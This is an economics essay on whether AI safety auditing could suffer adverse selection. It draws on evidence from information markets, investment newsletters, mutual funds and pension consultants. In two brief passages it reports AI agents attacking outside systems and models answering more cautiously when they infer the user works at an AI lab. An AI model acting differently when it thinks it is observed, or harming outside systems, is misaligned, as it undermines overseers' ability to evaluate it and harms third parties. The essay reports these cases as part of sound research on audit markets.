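Traders who dislike risk have another reason to sell their information. They can't comfortably bet enough to use all of it, and selling it spreads the risk over more people. García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, find that such a seller should either give a few clients the most precise information possible or sell very imprecise information to as many people as possible, as newsletters do. A vague newsletter may therefore come from someone who knows much more than it reveals, but checking whether subscribers make money requires performance records.

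A seller can also keep the information and sell something that depends on it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compare a direct sale, where buyers see some version of the seller's signal, with an indirect sale, where they buy shares in a portfolio the seller has chosen. If each share costs the same, a direct sale lets the seller capture more of what buyers would pay, while an indirect sale gives more control over how people use the information. Which one earns more then depends on how much market prices reveal. With more flexible pricing, the indirect sale always earns more. For AI risks, the obvious counterpart is an insurance policy whose premium reflects what the insurer knows about the system.

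In these models, someone who offers to sell information may still be well informed. The models also suggest that requiring sellers to be independent can weaken their incentive to investigate. Cabrales and Gottardi study a market in which discovering information is expensive and nobody can verify the reports. In their running example, film producers pay to find out which kind of film an actor suits. A producer who wants the actor has reason to mislead the others, so a regulator might allow only disinterested people to sell reports. This makes the reports more truthful, but a disinterested seller earns only fees and so invests even less in discovering information. Their model leaves out reputation, which might restore some of the incentive.

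If this carries over to AI, barring auditors from doing other paid work for developers would remove a motive to slant their reports, but it would also reduce the reward for being good at finding flaws.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

An auditor who finds a flaw in an AI system can make little money by trading on it. The auditor could bet against the developer's shares, but one flaw may barely move the price of a company that also sells advertising and cloud computing. The price won't react at all while the flaw stays secret, and the audit contract would probably forbid the bet anyway. An auditor therefore generally needs an employer, a client or a donor to get paid for finding dangerous flaws, while someone who can predict share prices can get rich alone. This makes the decision to sell much weaker evidence against an auditor's skill than against a share tipster's.

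Safety findings also tend to keep their value when shared, whereas a stock tip is worth less to each person as more people act on it. If ten hospitals use the same chatbot and each would lose $20m from a flaw, a strong audit that is worth $1.6m to one of them is worth $16m to the ten together. The auditor therefore doesn't face the competition that stops Admati and Pfleiderer's lone trader from selling.

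Arrow's problem becomes worse, though, because nine of the hospitals can wait for the tenth to pay. If the developer fixes the flaw, even hospitals that never heard of the audit benefit. Sharing a finding can also do harm if an attacker could use it before the developer fixes the flaw, so an auditor may have to keep it quiet for a while.

A more serious difference is that the auditor often needs the developer's consent, whereas an analyst can study a company's accounts without asking the company. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and reports that these companies have provided access to and free use of their models.

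*METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) describes how much METR depended on OpenAI when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. METR's staff worked on OpenAI's premises, with data OpenAI had assembled and about $400,000 of credits OpenAI had donated. OpenAI could redact the report. On the first two visits, the investigators had only 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and they received the full set on the third. Ottenheimer is a harsh critic of METR, but takes the main details from METR's own account.

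The need for consent makes the outside option more attractive, because a person who joins the developer gets the access along with the salary.

### What an able auditor could earn elsewhere

A job at a developer is the easiest outside option to price. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the development team, role for role. Krywko reports this view in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* and raises pay as an obstacle to finding such people. If Chiodo is right, auditors have to recruit from the professions that developers pay most.

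The available pay figures are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its estimate for ordinary researchers at frontier labs on salaries OpenAI staff have posted online, and its estimate for star researchers on news reports. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the top of the advertised range for several safety jobs. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, gives the highest salary METR was advertising in August. Ottenheimer quotes METR's later advertisement for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks.

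| Job | Yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Star researcher at a frontier developer | Over $30m | Epoch AI |
| Ordinary researcher at a frontier developer | About $1m | Epoch AI |
| METR, cyberattack investigator | $402,048 to $578,583 | Ottenheimer |
| METR, highest advertised in August 2026 | $503,000 | 金融界 |
| OpenAI, data scientist on safety | Up to $325,000 | InternetUA |
| Anthropic, safety-policy analyst | Up to $285,000 | InternetUA |
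| Postdoctoral researcher in AI | About $50,000 | Epoch AI |

Someone who could do frontier research at a developer would earn roughly half as much at METR. A policy analyst might earn no less, although developers' advertised pay may leave out shares and bonuses. The incentive to leave auditing is therefore strongest for people with the rarest technical skills, who are also the most likely to find an unfamiliar danger. METR probably also pays more than most auditors, and an auditor with fewer donors would have to pay less or charge more.

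This difference in pay matters in the worked example, where a strong audit costs $1.0m because it takes four people three months and each earns $1m a year. If they would accept $0.5m a year each, the audit would cost $0.5m. Strong auditors would stay in the market as long as they made up at least 21% of it, instead of 57%.

Demand for people who can find risks is growing. According to InternetUA, LinkedIn counted 91% more AI safety vacancies in October 2026 than a year earlier, and 169% more for analysts who investigate AI incidents. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that a Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions. New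 audit requirements could raise audit fees, but also what developers pay to keep the same people.

Other outside options pay less or are harder to price. A government institute offers early access to models. An insurer could use the same skill to decide which systems to cover. Bounties suit people who prefer to work alone. Ottenheimer reports that METR paid one in May to a stranger who found a bug that exposed its unpublished evaluation data.

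Researchers can also publish for free. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer the user is, and tend to answer more cautiously when they infer that the user works at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but any auditor can now check for them. Donors pay for the search and the findings are free, which is close to Arrow's ideal of free distribution. Bergemann and Ottaviani treat science as the leading example of a "nonmarket", where people produce information partly to contribute to public knowledge.

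### Whether a sense of mission could keep able auditors in the market

The theory of adverse selection assumes that able people leave when they can earn more elsewhere. But many people who look for dangers in AI do it to prevent a disaster, and some have turned down a great deal of money. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, which has 35 staff. At least some of them could presumably earn far more at a developer. Barnes told Business Insider that METR's growth was limited mainly by a shortage of talent, not money.

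Strong auditors may need to give up only a little money to stop the market from collapsing. In the worked example with equal numbers of strong and weak auditors, buyers pay $0.9m and a strong auditor loses $0.1m on each audit. For a team of four, that is $25,000 each for three months' work. A researcher who moves from a $1m job at a developer to a $500,000 job at METR gives up $125,000 over the same period. If strong auditors are typically willing to give up that much, they can stay in the market even though buyers can't recognise them.

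A sense of mission may also appeal most to the people who are best at the work, because they achieve more. Suppose every audit team puts the same private value on each serious flaw it finds, as if it were extra pay. A strong team finds eight times as many flaws as a weak one, so it gets eight times as much of this extra reward. At a price of $0.9m, the strong team will stay in the market if it values each find at $1.25m or more. If the price has already fallen to $0.2m, it has to value each find at $10m or more.

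For selection to favour strong auditors, in the sense that they would work for less than weak ones, each find would have to be worth much more to the auditor, about $12.9m. That is the $0.9m difference in cost between strong and weak audits divided by the difference of 0.07 finds per audit. At that value, both kinds of auditor would work for nothing. If strong audits cost only $0.5m, the figure would fall to about $5.7m. A sense of mission can therefore fairly easily keep strong auditors in a market with a decent price, but it would have to be extraordinary for them to undercut weak ones.

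The argument also depends on auditors knowing how good they are. A weak auditor that believes it finds 80% of flaws will expect the same sense of achievement as a strong one and make the same sacrifice. Low pay can't separate strong auditors from weak ones, since a salary of $100,000 may attract both a devoted expert and someone with no better offer. A nonprofit can do better by testing applicants before hiring them. It can then be a strong auditor even if its clients can't tell, provided that the people who design the tests are skilled themselves.

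To attract someone who wants to prevent a disaster, auditing must also be the best way to do that. Such a person might do more good inside a developer, with access to unreleased models and colleagues who can fix what they find. Contracts that let a developer hide bad news would drive these people away first, because they care most about what happens to their findings. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators at Anthropic about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact means losing on safety. The proposal's appeal to evaluators who want to prevent a disaster would depend heavily on how often Anthropic used that right.

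Finally, there must be enough such people. METR could not fill its vacancies at salaries of half a million dollars a year, and Barnes would like a team many times larger. Those most willing to take a pay cut have probably taken it already. A small, donor-funded field can rely largely on its workers' commitment, but mandatory audits several times a year would need many more auditors, most of whom would probably compare the salary with what a developer offers.

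## What the records of investment newsletters show

In the economic models, a person who sells tips may know a great deal or nothing. Researchers can check this for investment newsletters, which tell subscribers which shares to buy or when to own shares at all. Metrick (2002), in *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics*, counted over 500 active letters with about two million subscribers. A small staff typically writes each one, and the business dates from the early 1900s.

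### Why newsletters make a good test

Starting a newsletter takes little money and no proof of ability, so weak sellers can enter freely. The advice is also easy to score, because each recommendation can soon be checked against market prices. Most of the research uses the files of Mark Hulbert, who in 1980 launched the Hulbert Financial Digest, a newsletter that scored other newsletters. Before that, according to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*, subscribers couldn't tell which letters were any good, and some publishers advertised misleading results. The digest closed in February 2016, but Hulbert Ratings' *Investment Newsletter Performance* continues the scores by the same method, buying and selling when an adviser recommends it.

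The records date each recommendation by the day the newsletter arrived in the post, so a publisher can't claim afterwards to have foreseen a crash. They also include newsletters that closed. A study of only the survivors would overrate the group, because it would miss the advisers who did badly enough to quit. In the first large study, only 13 of 237 newsletters ran for the whole 13 years, and the others started later or stopped earlier.

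### Advice on when to own shares

*Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) examined those 237 letters from June 1980 to December 1992. Each letter recommended a split between shares and cash. Some advisers offered several strategies, each counted as a separate letter.

An adviser who keeps half of readers' money in cash will usually earn them less than the stock market would, but with smaller swings. Graham and Harvey therefore compared strategies of equal volatility, meaning that their returns varied by the same amount. For their first measure, they mixed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with Treasury bills until the mixture was as volatile as the newsletter's strategy. A newsletter half as volatile as the index would be compared with a portfolio about half in shares. For the second,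 they scaled the newsletter's strategy up or down until it was as volatile as the index.

On the first measure, 200 of the 237 letters (84%) did worse than the matched portfolio, and on the second, 183 (77%) did. A portfolio that followed all the letters equally earned 11.3% a year before trading costs, against 15.9% for the S&P 500. About two-thirds of that gap arose because the letters together were only about half as volatile as the index. They earned 1.5 percentage points a year less than a mixture of equal volatility. In the 1994 version of the study, fewer than 25% of letters beat the matched portfolio. LeCompte, in *Classic Papers*, reports a figure of fewer than 35% from the February 1995 version.

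If advisers had only guessed, and their readers had paid no trading costs, their advice should have beaten a matched portfolio about half the time. The letters beat it less often, perhaps partly because some advisers bet against a rising market. Before costs, the Dines Letter's advice earned 12.4% a year for readers who only moved between shares and cash, but lost 0.4% a year for those who also bet on falling prices. All the letters faced the same market, so a few misleading years could have hurt many of them at once.

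Individual records varied widely, even for the same adviser. Bob Nurock had seven strategies in the database, one of which earned 22.5% a year while another lost 11.8% a year. An adviser with that many strategies can advertise the best one.

Graham and Harvey also asked whether a good record predicted another good year. The table gives the chance that a newsletter would beat the S&P 500 the following year at equal volatility.

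| Length of the run | Chance of beating the index after good years | Chance of beating the index after bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| 2 years | 47.6% | 33.5% |
| 3 years | 45.2% | 28.9% |
| 4 years | 54.5% | 23.8% |

A subscriber can learn almost nothing from a single good year. Longer runs are more informative, but mostly for identifying newsletters to avoid. After four bad years, a newsletter had less than a one-in-four chance of a good one, while after four good years its chances were only about even. Long winning runs were also uncommon, with 30 cases of three good years in a row in the data, compared with 168 of three bad ones.

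In *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*, Graham and Harvey (1997) later examined 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found that the letters as a group had no special information about the market's direction. They added that letters on a "hot streak", a recent run of correct calls, may still provide valuable information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsletter Writers--What Do They Know?*, the average letter in the study would have earned 12.6% a year between December 1990 and December 1995, compared with 16% for a passive strategy, and Harvey said that 16.5% of the letters gave valuable advice by one measure.

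According to a CBS News report on Hulbert's longer records, subscribers who always followed the top tenth of letters over the previous three years earned 9.6% a year from 1984 to 2010, while the S&P 500 earned 12.0%. Choosing by five-year records did no better. These figures aren't adjusted for risk. The letters were also ranked by returns, which an ordinary subscriber would look at, instead of by correct calls, so the results don't quite contradict the 1997 finding.

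### Advice on which shares to buy

Other letters recommend particular shares. Metrick (1998), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, studied the complete recommendations of 153 of them over 17 years, again including those that closed. Their average abnormal return, meaning the return above that of a suitable benchmark, was close to zero. Some letters had excellent records, but no more of them than chance would produce, and the best record was no more extreme than one would expect among so many. Buying what the recent winners recommended didn't earn an abnormal return either.

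Jaffe and Mahoney (1998), in *The Performance of Investment Newsletters*, reached much the same result with Hulbert's files for 1980 to 1996. LeCompte reports in *Classic Paper* that a letter in the study typically recommended 10 to 16 shares, and that the recommended portfolios earned 1.32% a month against 1.26% for the S&P 500. That advantage of about 0.7 percentage points a year is before trading costs, and following the letters meant trading much more than mutual funds do. The advantage also disappeared when Jaffe and Mahoney compared the recommended shares with others of similar company size, price and book value.

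Letters with high returns tended to have high returns again, but this pattern disappeared after the same adjustment. A letter that favours fast-growing companies will do well while such companies do well, and its subscribers may mistake this preference for skill. Advisers also tended to recommend shares that had already risen.

Jaffe and Mahoney also found that letters with poor records were more likely to close. If most of the difference between records is luck, these closures mainly remove unlucky letters and do little to raise the quality of those that remain.

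### How much skill the studies could have missed

A newsletter writer can have skill that no statistical test would find. Metrick calculates that for a typical portfolio of 100 stocks followed for ten years, the standard error of the abnormal return (the typical distance between the measured figure and the true one) is about 3% a year. The range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time is then about 12 percentage points wide. The range can be much wider with fewer stocks or a shorter history, and most newsletters recommend far fewer than 100 stocks.

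Suppose an adviser truly beats the benchmark by 3% a year, a very valuable skill. If the standard error over ten years is 3%, the adviser's results for that period would have only about a 17% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. It would take about 40 years for the true advantage to be twice the standard error. Among 153 advisers with no skill, the luckiest would typically appear to beat the benchmark by about 8% a year over ten years.

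Group results don't rule out a skilled minority. If none of the 153 letters had any skill, about four would pass the test with good records by luck. If 15 of them had a true advantage of 3% a year, the expected number would rise only to about six, which is hard to distinguish from four, and the average return of the whole group would rise by only 0.3% a year. Metrick concluded that he could make strong statements only about the average of all letters over the whole period.

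The evidence therefore suggests that the average subscriber got no measurable skill for the fee. About two million people subscribed anyway, and the trade is roughly a century old. Some may have paid for ideas or entertainment, and the letters also offer advice that the studies didn't score. Still, these buyers had better evidence than relying parties in AI usually have, because they could check a share tip against the market price the next day.

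### Newer tips, paid and free

Later research on paid tips agrees with the older studies. In *Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?*, Brown, Cao-Alvira and Powers (2013) followed 220 recommendations that one newsletter made between 2001 and 2010. The newsletter cost $995 a year and had just under 10,000 subscribers, which would bring in almost $10m a year if they all paid full price. It recommended companies whose own executives and directors had been buying shares, relying mostly on public filings to identify them.

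Prices rose by an abnormal 2.12% within about a day of each recommendation and began to fall back about 13 trading days later. The recommended portfolio's long-run abnormal return was indistinguishable from zero. A subscriber who saw the jump could easily have credited the adviser with foresight, but the cause was probably other subscribers buying. One of the researchers had a business relationship with the publisher, though the finding is unflattering to the publisher.

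*Does Following the Motley Fool's Recommendations Provide Abnormal Returns?*, a University of Gothenburg study, extends the evidence to March 2026. It covers shares that the Motley Fool, an American seller of investment advice, recommended between January 2016 and April 2021. The estimated abnormal returns were positive but mostly not statistically significant, and those that were significant ceased to be so when the researchers removed the most extreme 1% of recommendations at each end. Removing these recommendations might hide an adviser's talent for finding rare, enormous winners, but a handful of shares is too few to distinguish that talent from luck.

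Free advice on social media seems to be worse. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes research by Papies and Jacobsen on 231 YouTube channels and about 46,000 videos from 2016 to 2022. They assumed that a viewer acted on each recommendation a day later and held the position for a year. The median portfolio fell 43 percentage points behind the S&P 500. The recommended shares had usually beaten the market before the video appeared and trailed it afterwards. Subscriber numbers, views and verified status did not help to identify the better channels. Only a focus on cryptocurrency was associated with higher returns, and it carried much greater risk. Betting tips also lost money in *The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers* (2026), which simulated the results of following Nigerian tipsters. Followers of every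 tipster lost between 29% and 43% of their money.

Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, did find skill among some of the more than 29,000 people who gave free advice on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Using 72 million posts, they classed 28% of them as skilled, with abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month on average, and 17% as unskilled. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that their advice was reliably bad, and following it lost 2.3% a month.

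These figures depend on a statistical model's assumptions about how skill and luck vary between people. An advantage of 2.6% a month compounds to about 36% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the newsletter results. But Kakhbod and colleagues also cite Dim (2022), who studied Seeking Alpha, a website with a more select group of contributors, and found that 56% of them predicted returns correctly.

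On StockTwits, skilled users had fewer followers than everyone else. They also posted less and tended to go against recent news and price movements, so other users could have partly identified them by their habits. Most either didn't notice these habits or didn't care about them. If buyers of assurance behave the same way, good auditors could lose business even when their quality is partly visible.

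### Whether skilled people stayed out

The absence of skill in the newsletters' records fits two explanations equally well. One is adverse selection, in which people who can predict prices stay out of the market because they have better options than selling newsletters. The other is that hardly anyone can predict prices, in which case the market would have few if any strong sellers to lose. Competition between traders pushes prices towards the best available estimate of what shares are worth, so even a clever and diligent analyst may have nothing to add.

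Some people outside the newsletter business certainly know more than those in it. Metrick, with Jeng and Zeckhauser, tracked the shares that American executives and directors bought in their own companies between 1975 and 1996. Held for six months, these purchases beat the market by 10.2 percentage points a year, and by 0.50% to 0.67% a month after adjusting for risk and other factors. So tests of this kind can detect a large advantage when there is enough data. But these insiders owe their advantage to their positions and couldn't lawfully sell their companies' secrets to subscribers, so their success doesn't establish that gifted outside analysts are avoiding the newsletter business.

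Jaffe and Mahoney found that the newsletters that closed were the poor performers. This is some evidence against adverse selection, which predicts that the best sellers leave first. The evidence is weak because luck affects performance records so much, and because the most skilled people may never have started a newsletter. If they went to manage funds, fund managers' records should show more skill than newsletters' records do.

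Hulbert's published scores provide another partial test. If talented advisers had stayed out of the market because subscribers couldn't recognise them, the scores should have attracted some after 1980. The studies found no sign of this, but a new adviser with a real advantage of 3% a year would have needed decades to prove it, so the scores may have been too noisy to attract anyone.

A better test would compare people's records before they decided whether to sell. Seeking Alpha made this possible on 2 April 2015, when it began letting contributors charge for advice they had previously given away. Within three weeks, one contributor was earning at a rate of $200,000 a year (Roush 2015, *Seeking Alpha contributor hits $200,000 in annualized revenue*). If there was adverse selection, the contributors who began to charge should have had worse earlier records than equally popular ones who didn't,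 and the best contributors should have been the most likely to leave for jobs in finance. If skill is merely rare, the two groups' earlier records should look alike. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

The answer matters for AI because the explanation that skill is rare may not apply to auditors. Competition among investors quickly corrects a mispriced share, but a flaw in an AI system remains until someone finds and fixes it. Auditors may therefore differ in ability much more than newsletter writers do, in which case adverse selection could drive more skill out of the market.

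## What the records of fund managers and their advisers show

Someone who is good at picking shares can earn more by managing money than by writing a newsletter. A mutual fund sells information indirectly. It pools investors' money, and the manager usually takes a fixed percentage of it each year, so a fund that grows from $100m to $10bn brings in a hundred times as much at the same rate. If talented people avoided newsletters for this reason, their skill should show up in mutual funds' records.

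### How often funds beat the market

Fund managers' records at first look as poor as the newsletters'. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) reports that 79% of active American funds that buy large companies' shares returned less than the S&P 500 in 2025, up from 65% in 2024. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts the figure at 67% for the first half of 2026. Those six months should have been fairly easy for managers, because smaller companies rose faster than the S&P 500 and managers who also bought their shares gained.

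Both reports come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money when investors choose funds that copy its indices. But it also publishes figures that favour active managers, such as its finding that only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index in the same six months.

Morningstar (2026), which rates funds, compares active funds with the average index fund of the same type, so both sides of the comparison bear costs. In the year to June 2026, just over 40% of active funds, and 36% of active American share funds, survived and beat that average. Over ten years, only 5% of active funds specialising in large, fast-growing American companies did so. The two publishers differ in method and in what they sell, but both find that most active share funds in America do worse than the cheap alternative of tracking an index.

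Top-performing funds seldom stay on top for long. Ganti and colleagues followed the 505 American share funds that ranked in the top quarter in 2021, and none stayed there in each of the next four years. If rankings were random, each fund would have had a (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%, chance of doing so, so we would expect about two of the 505 to manage it.

A different starting year gives nearly the opposite result, so that finding doesn't prove the winners were lucky. Of the funds in the top quarter in 2023, 33% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, more than five times the 6.25% expected by chance. Managers are unlikely to have become skilled in 2023. The same kinds of shares probably led the market from 2023 to 2025, after a different kind had led in 2022.

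The longer rankings of large-company funds fit this explanation. Almost half of the funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022 were in the top quarter for 2023 to 2025, compared with only 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter. Luck alone would not produce this reversal. Like newsletters, funds seem to do well or badly depending on how their preferred type of share performs, so a yearly ranking is weak evidence that a manager is good or bad.

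### Why skill may leave nothing for investors

Even a perfect measure of investors' returns might not reveal skill. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, imagine a manager who can beat the market. Investors notice and put money into the fund. But the manager has only so many good ideas, and large orders move prices against the fund, so each extra dollar earns less than the last. Investors keep adding money until they expect no more from this fund than from an index fund.

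Suppose investors expect the manager's ideas to beat the index by *φ* before any costs. The manager charges a fee *f*, as a share of assets, and actively managing a fund of size *q* costs *C*(*q*). What investors expect to gain over the index is then

*φ* − *C*(*q*)/*q* − *f*

and money flows in or out until this is zero. In the following invented example, the fee is 1% and trading costs 1% of the fund for every $1bn in it.

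| Invented example | Strong manager, before investors notice | Strong manager, after money arrives | Weaker manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of fund | $1bn | $4bn | $1bn |
| Edge before costs | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Trading costs | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Fee | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Left for investors | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fee income | $10m | $40m | $10m |

Once the money has arrived, investors do no better with the strong manager than with the weaker one. The difference in skill affects only the size of the fund and the manager's earnings. If an excellent year persuades investors that the strong manager's edge is 6%, the fund will grow to $5bn and investors will again earn nothing extra. Investors are therefore sensible to chase good performance, although it doesn't predict good returns for them.

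The strong manager can earn even more by putting only $2.5bn into their own ideas and the rest into an index. Those ideas earn $125m before trading costs of $62.5m. The remaining $62.5m equals a 1% fee on a fund of $6.25bn, which investors will accept. So a huge fund that mostly resembles the index may still have a gifted manager.

Berk and Green's model of the fund market is nearly the reverse of Akerlof's market. Managers know no more about their own ability than investors do, and both learn about it from the same published returns. Better managers attract more money and earn more, so they have no reason to leave. Berk and Green deliberately excluded adverse selection and moral hazard to see how much of the evidence they could explain without either.

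Berk and Green could match how long funds survive and how strongly money follows returns only by assuming a lot of skill. They had to suppose that the average manager's edge was 6.5% a year before costs, in which case about 80% of managers would beat their fees on the first dollar they invested. They chose these values by eye, inferring skill from investors' behaviour and funds' survival instead of measuring it directly.

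Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model also errs in how it treats a fund's own gains and losses, which push the fund away from its best size. In Farnsworth's alternative, managers claim to be skilled at interpreting public information, and investors gradually learn whether they are. Money still follows performance, but investors also judge each manager against rivals.

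### Two readings of the fund data

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) tested the theory on American share funds from 1984 to 2006. If Berk and Green are right, funds should beat comparable passive portfolios before fees and match them afterwards. The funds' size-weighted abnormal return was close to zero before fees, between −0.05% and 0.13% a year on the two main measures. After fees it was between −0.8% and −1.0%, so investors lost roughly what they paid in fees.

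Fama and French also object on arithmetic grounds that active investors can't all have an edge. All investors together own the whole market, so if index investors earn the market's return, active investors as a group must earn it too, before costs. One active investor's gain from clever trading is therefore another's loss. Mutual funds could still have an edge over people who trade outside them, but the size-weighted figures show little sign of it.

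To look for skilled individuals, they ran 10,000 simulations of the same funds' histories with every manager's true abnormal return set to zero. Before fees, the real funds had more very good and very bad records than the simulated ones. The real records best fit a distribution of true abnormal returns centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.25% a year. In that distribution, about 16% of funds would add more than 1.25% a year before fees, and about 2% would add more than 2.5%. After fees, the real funds did worse across nearly all of the distribution than they would have if every manager had just enough skill to cover the costs.

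That is still more skill than Metrick found among newsletters, where excellent records were no more common than luck would produce. And the method may understate skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that the method can miss skill even when some funds earn large abnormal returns. They also show that a rival method, which had produced stronger evidence of skill, too often detects skill when none exists.

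Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue against measuring skill in percentages. In the example above, both funds earn 1% over the index after trading costs and before fees, so their managers look equally skilled. But in dollars, one fund takes $40m a year from the market and the other $10m.

One real-life case is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40m, and in his last five by 0.2% a month on assets that eventually passed $10bn. The value he extracted rose from under $1m a month to over $20m, although his percentage returns alone would suggest he had lost nine-tenths of his talent.

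Measured this way, the average fund added about $3.2m a year, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years. About half of that value came from spreading investors' money across more markets, and the other half from picking shares and timing the market. A fund's current fee income predicted its future value added better than its past value added did. Investors apparently knew something about managers that wasn't evident from past results alone.

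The two pairs of economists disagree partly because they chose different benchmarks. Fama and French used theoretical portfolios that cost nothing to run. Berk and van Binsbergen used Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought, and their sample included active funds that hold foreign shares. They did not find the loss to investors that Fama and French found, because the average fund's return after fees couldn't be distinguished from the benchmark's.

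Neither pair of researchers finds that the average investor gained from hiring an active manager. They disagree about whether managers earned their fees from gains in the market or at their clients' expense. Berk and van Binsbergen seem to measure what matters more for adverse selection, which is whether able people enter the business and earn more there. They find that able people do, although they also expect charlatans wherever skill is hard to measure.

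Morningstar's figures suggest that ordinary investors also have some skill at choosing funds. In 16 of 20 categories, active funds did better over ten years when weighted by the money in them than when counted equally. So a public record may help buyers find better sellers even when experts disagree about what it proves.

### Whether the argument applies to auditors

Berk and Green argue that fund managers can be skilled even if their investors don't beat the market. A similar argument would be a poor defence for an AI auditor with no results to show, because competition doesn't remove flaws in AI systems the way it removes mispricing in shares.

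Competition for strong auditors could raise their fees enough to use up the buyer's profit. In the earlier worked example, a strong audit is worth $1.6m to a hospital chain. If everyone could see which auditors were strong, those auditors might charge almost that much, and the hospitals would gain little, like investors in a popular fund. But the auditors would still find 80% of the flaws. Their skill should therefore remain visible to anyone able to count the flaws found and missed, even though a fund manager's skill can vanish from clients' returns. If expensive auditors find no more flaws than cheap ones in a fair test, the obvious conclusion is that they are no better.

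Growth could weaken an auditor much as it weakens a fund. Suppose six experts do ten audits a year and find 80% of serious flaws. Their reputation brings in forty clients, so they hire juniors and spend a day on each audit instead of a week. Their detection rate might halve, and the new clients would be relying on a record the firm earned before it expanded. The experts could instead keep the firm small and raise the price, but only if buyers still believed the audits were worth paying more for.

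A more basic problem is that investors in Berk and Green's model learn from every return, whereas a clean report from an auditor gives clients no comparable measure of performance. Investors can also withdraw their money. Ganti and colleagues found that 23% of American equity funds in the bottom quarter for five-year performance closed or merged in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Without a measure of performance, clients can't move steadily towards the better auditors, and nothing raises those auditors' pay enough to keep them. Until somebody measures detection rates, AI auditing will resemble Akerlof's market more than the market for funds.

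### The people who recommend fund managers

Pension funds and university endowments often pay investment consultants to recommend fund managers. Consultants are a closer parallel to auditors than fund managers are, because they examine other companies and sell opinions about them. Unlike with most AI auditors, the client who relies on the opinion also chooses and pays the consultant. If consultants' opinions are still worth little, then payment by the inspected company can't be the only problem in such markets.

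*Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) studies consultants' recommendations of American share funds from 1999 to 2011. An average of 29 consultants a year answered the survey it uses, and those who answered in 2011 had 90% of the world market.

Past returns had little influence on what consultants recommended. A fund that moved from the bottom to the top on past performance gained about half a recommendation. The same move in consultants' ratings of the manager's investment process, such as how capable the staff seemed and how consistent their philosophy was, added about six. Better service, including useful reports and good presentations to the consultants, added just over one. Consultants had reason to discount past returns, which predict little about future returns, but the qualities they preferred were no better a guide.

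If a third of consultants began to recommend a fund, clients typically added enough money to increase its size by about 10%, or $0.8bn, within a year. Yet when each recommendation is counted equally, the recommended funds earned about one percentage point a year less than the others. They fell short because consultants tended to pick large funds, which did worse. Even after adjusting for size, Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations added value.

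Funds that had just gained consultants' recommendations did no better over the next year than funds that had just lost them. Berk and Green's argument might partly excuse the consultants, because the money that follows a good recommendation could remove the manager's advantage, but much of that money was still arriving during the year. In any case, the clients paid for advice that didn't improve their returns.

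Jenkinson and colleagues suggest three reasons why clients keep paying. Consultants may give clients the confidence to invest at all. They also shield clients from blame if a chosen manager does badly. And clients may not know that the advice adds nothing, because consultants don't disclose their own past recommendations, even though they insist on seeing every fund manager's results.

The law adds to the demand for investment consultants. British pension trustees must take written advice on investments from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified, which usually means hiring a consultant. Trustees can meet this duty with worthless advice, as long as the adviser looks suitable. Weak AI auditors benefit from the same kind of demand, which comes from buyers who need only a certificate.

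Pay also gives people who are good at judging fund managers a reason to leave advisory work. According to *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), a client with about $1bn paid a consultant about 0.02% of that a year, or $200,000, for advice of all kinds. The fund managers would typically charge around 0.5%, or $5m. Consultants have also been moving into managing clients' money, for which they collect a fraction of the assets. These mandates grew from $91bn in 2007 to $443bn in 2012. This doesn't establish that the best consultants stopped giving advice, but they had an incentive to do so, as adverse selection requires.

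### How consultants inflated their own records

Consultants advertise the results of the products they recommend. Cookson and colleagues checked these claims using the private records of three leading firms for 2006 to 2015, which Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had obtained. On average, the firms claimed that their recommended products beat the benchmark by 1.73% a year. Compared with similar products that clients could have bought instead, the recommended ones earned 0.20% a year less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

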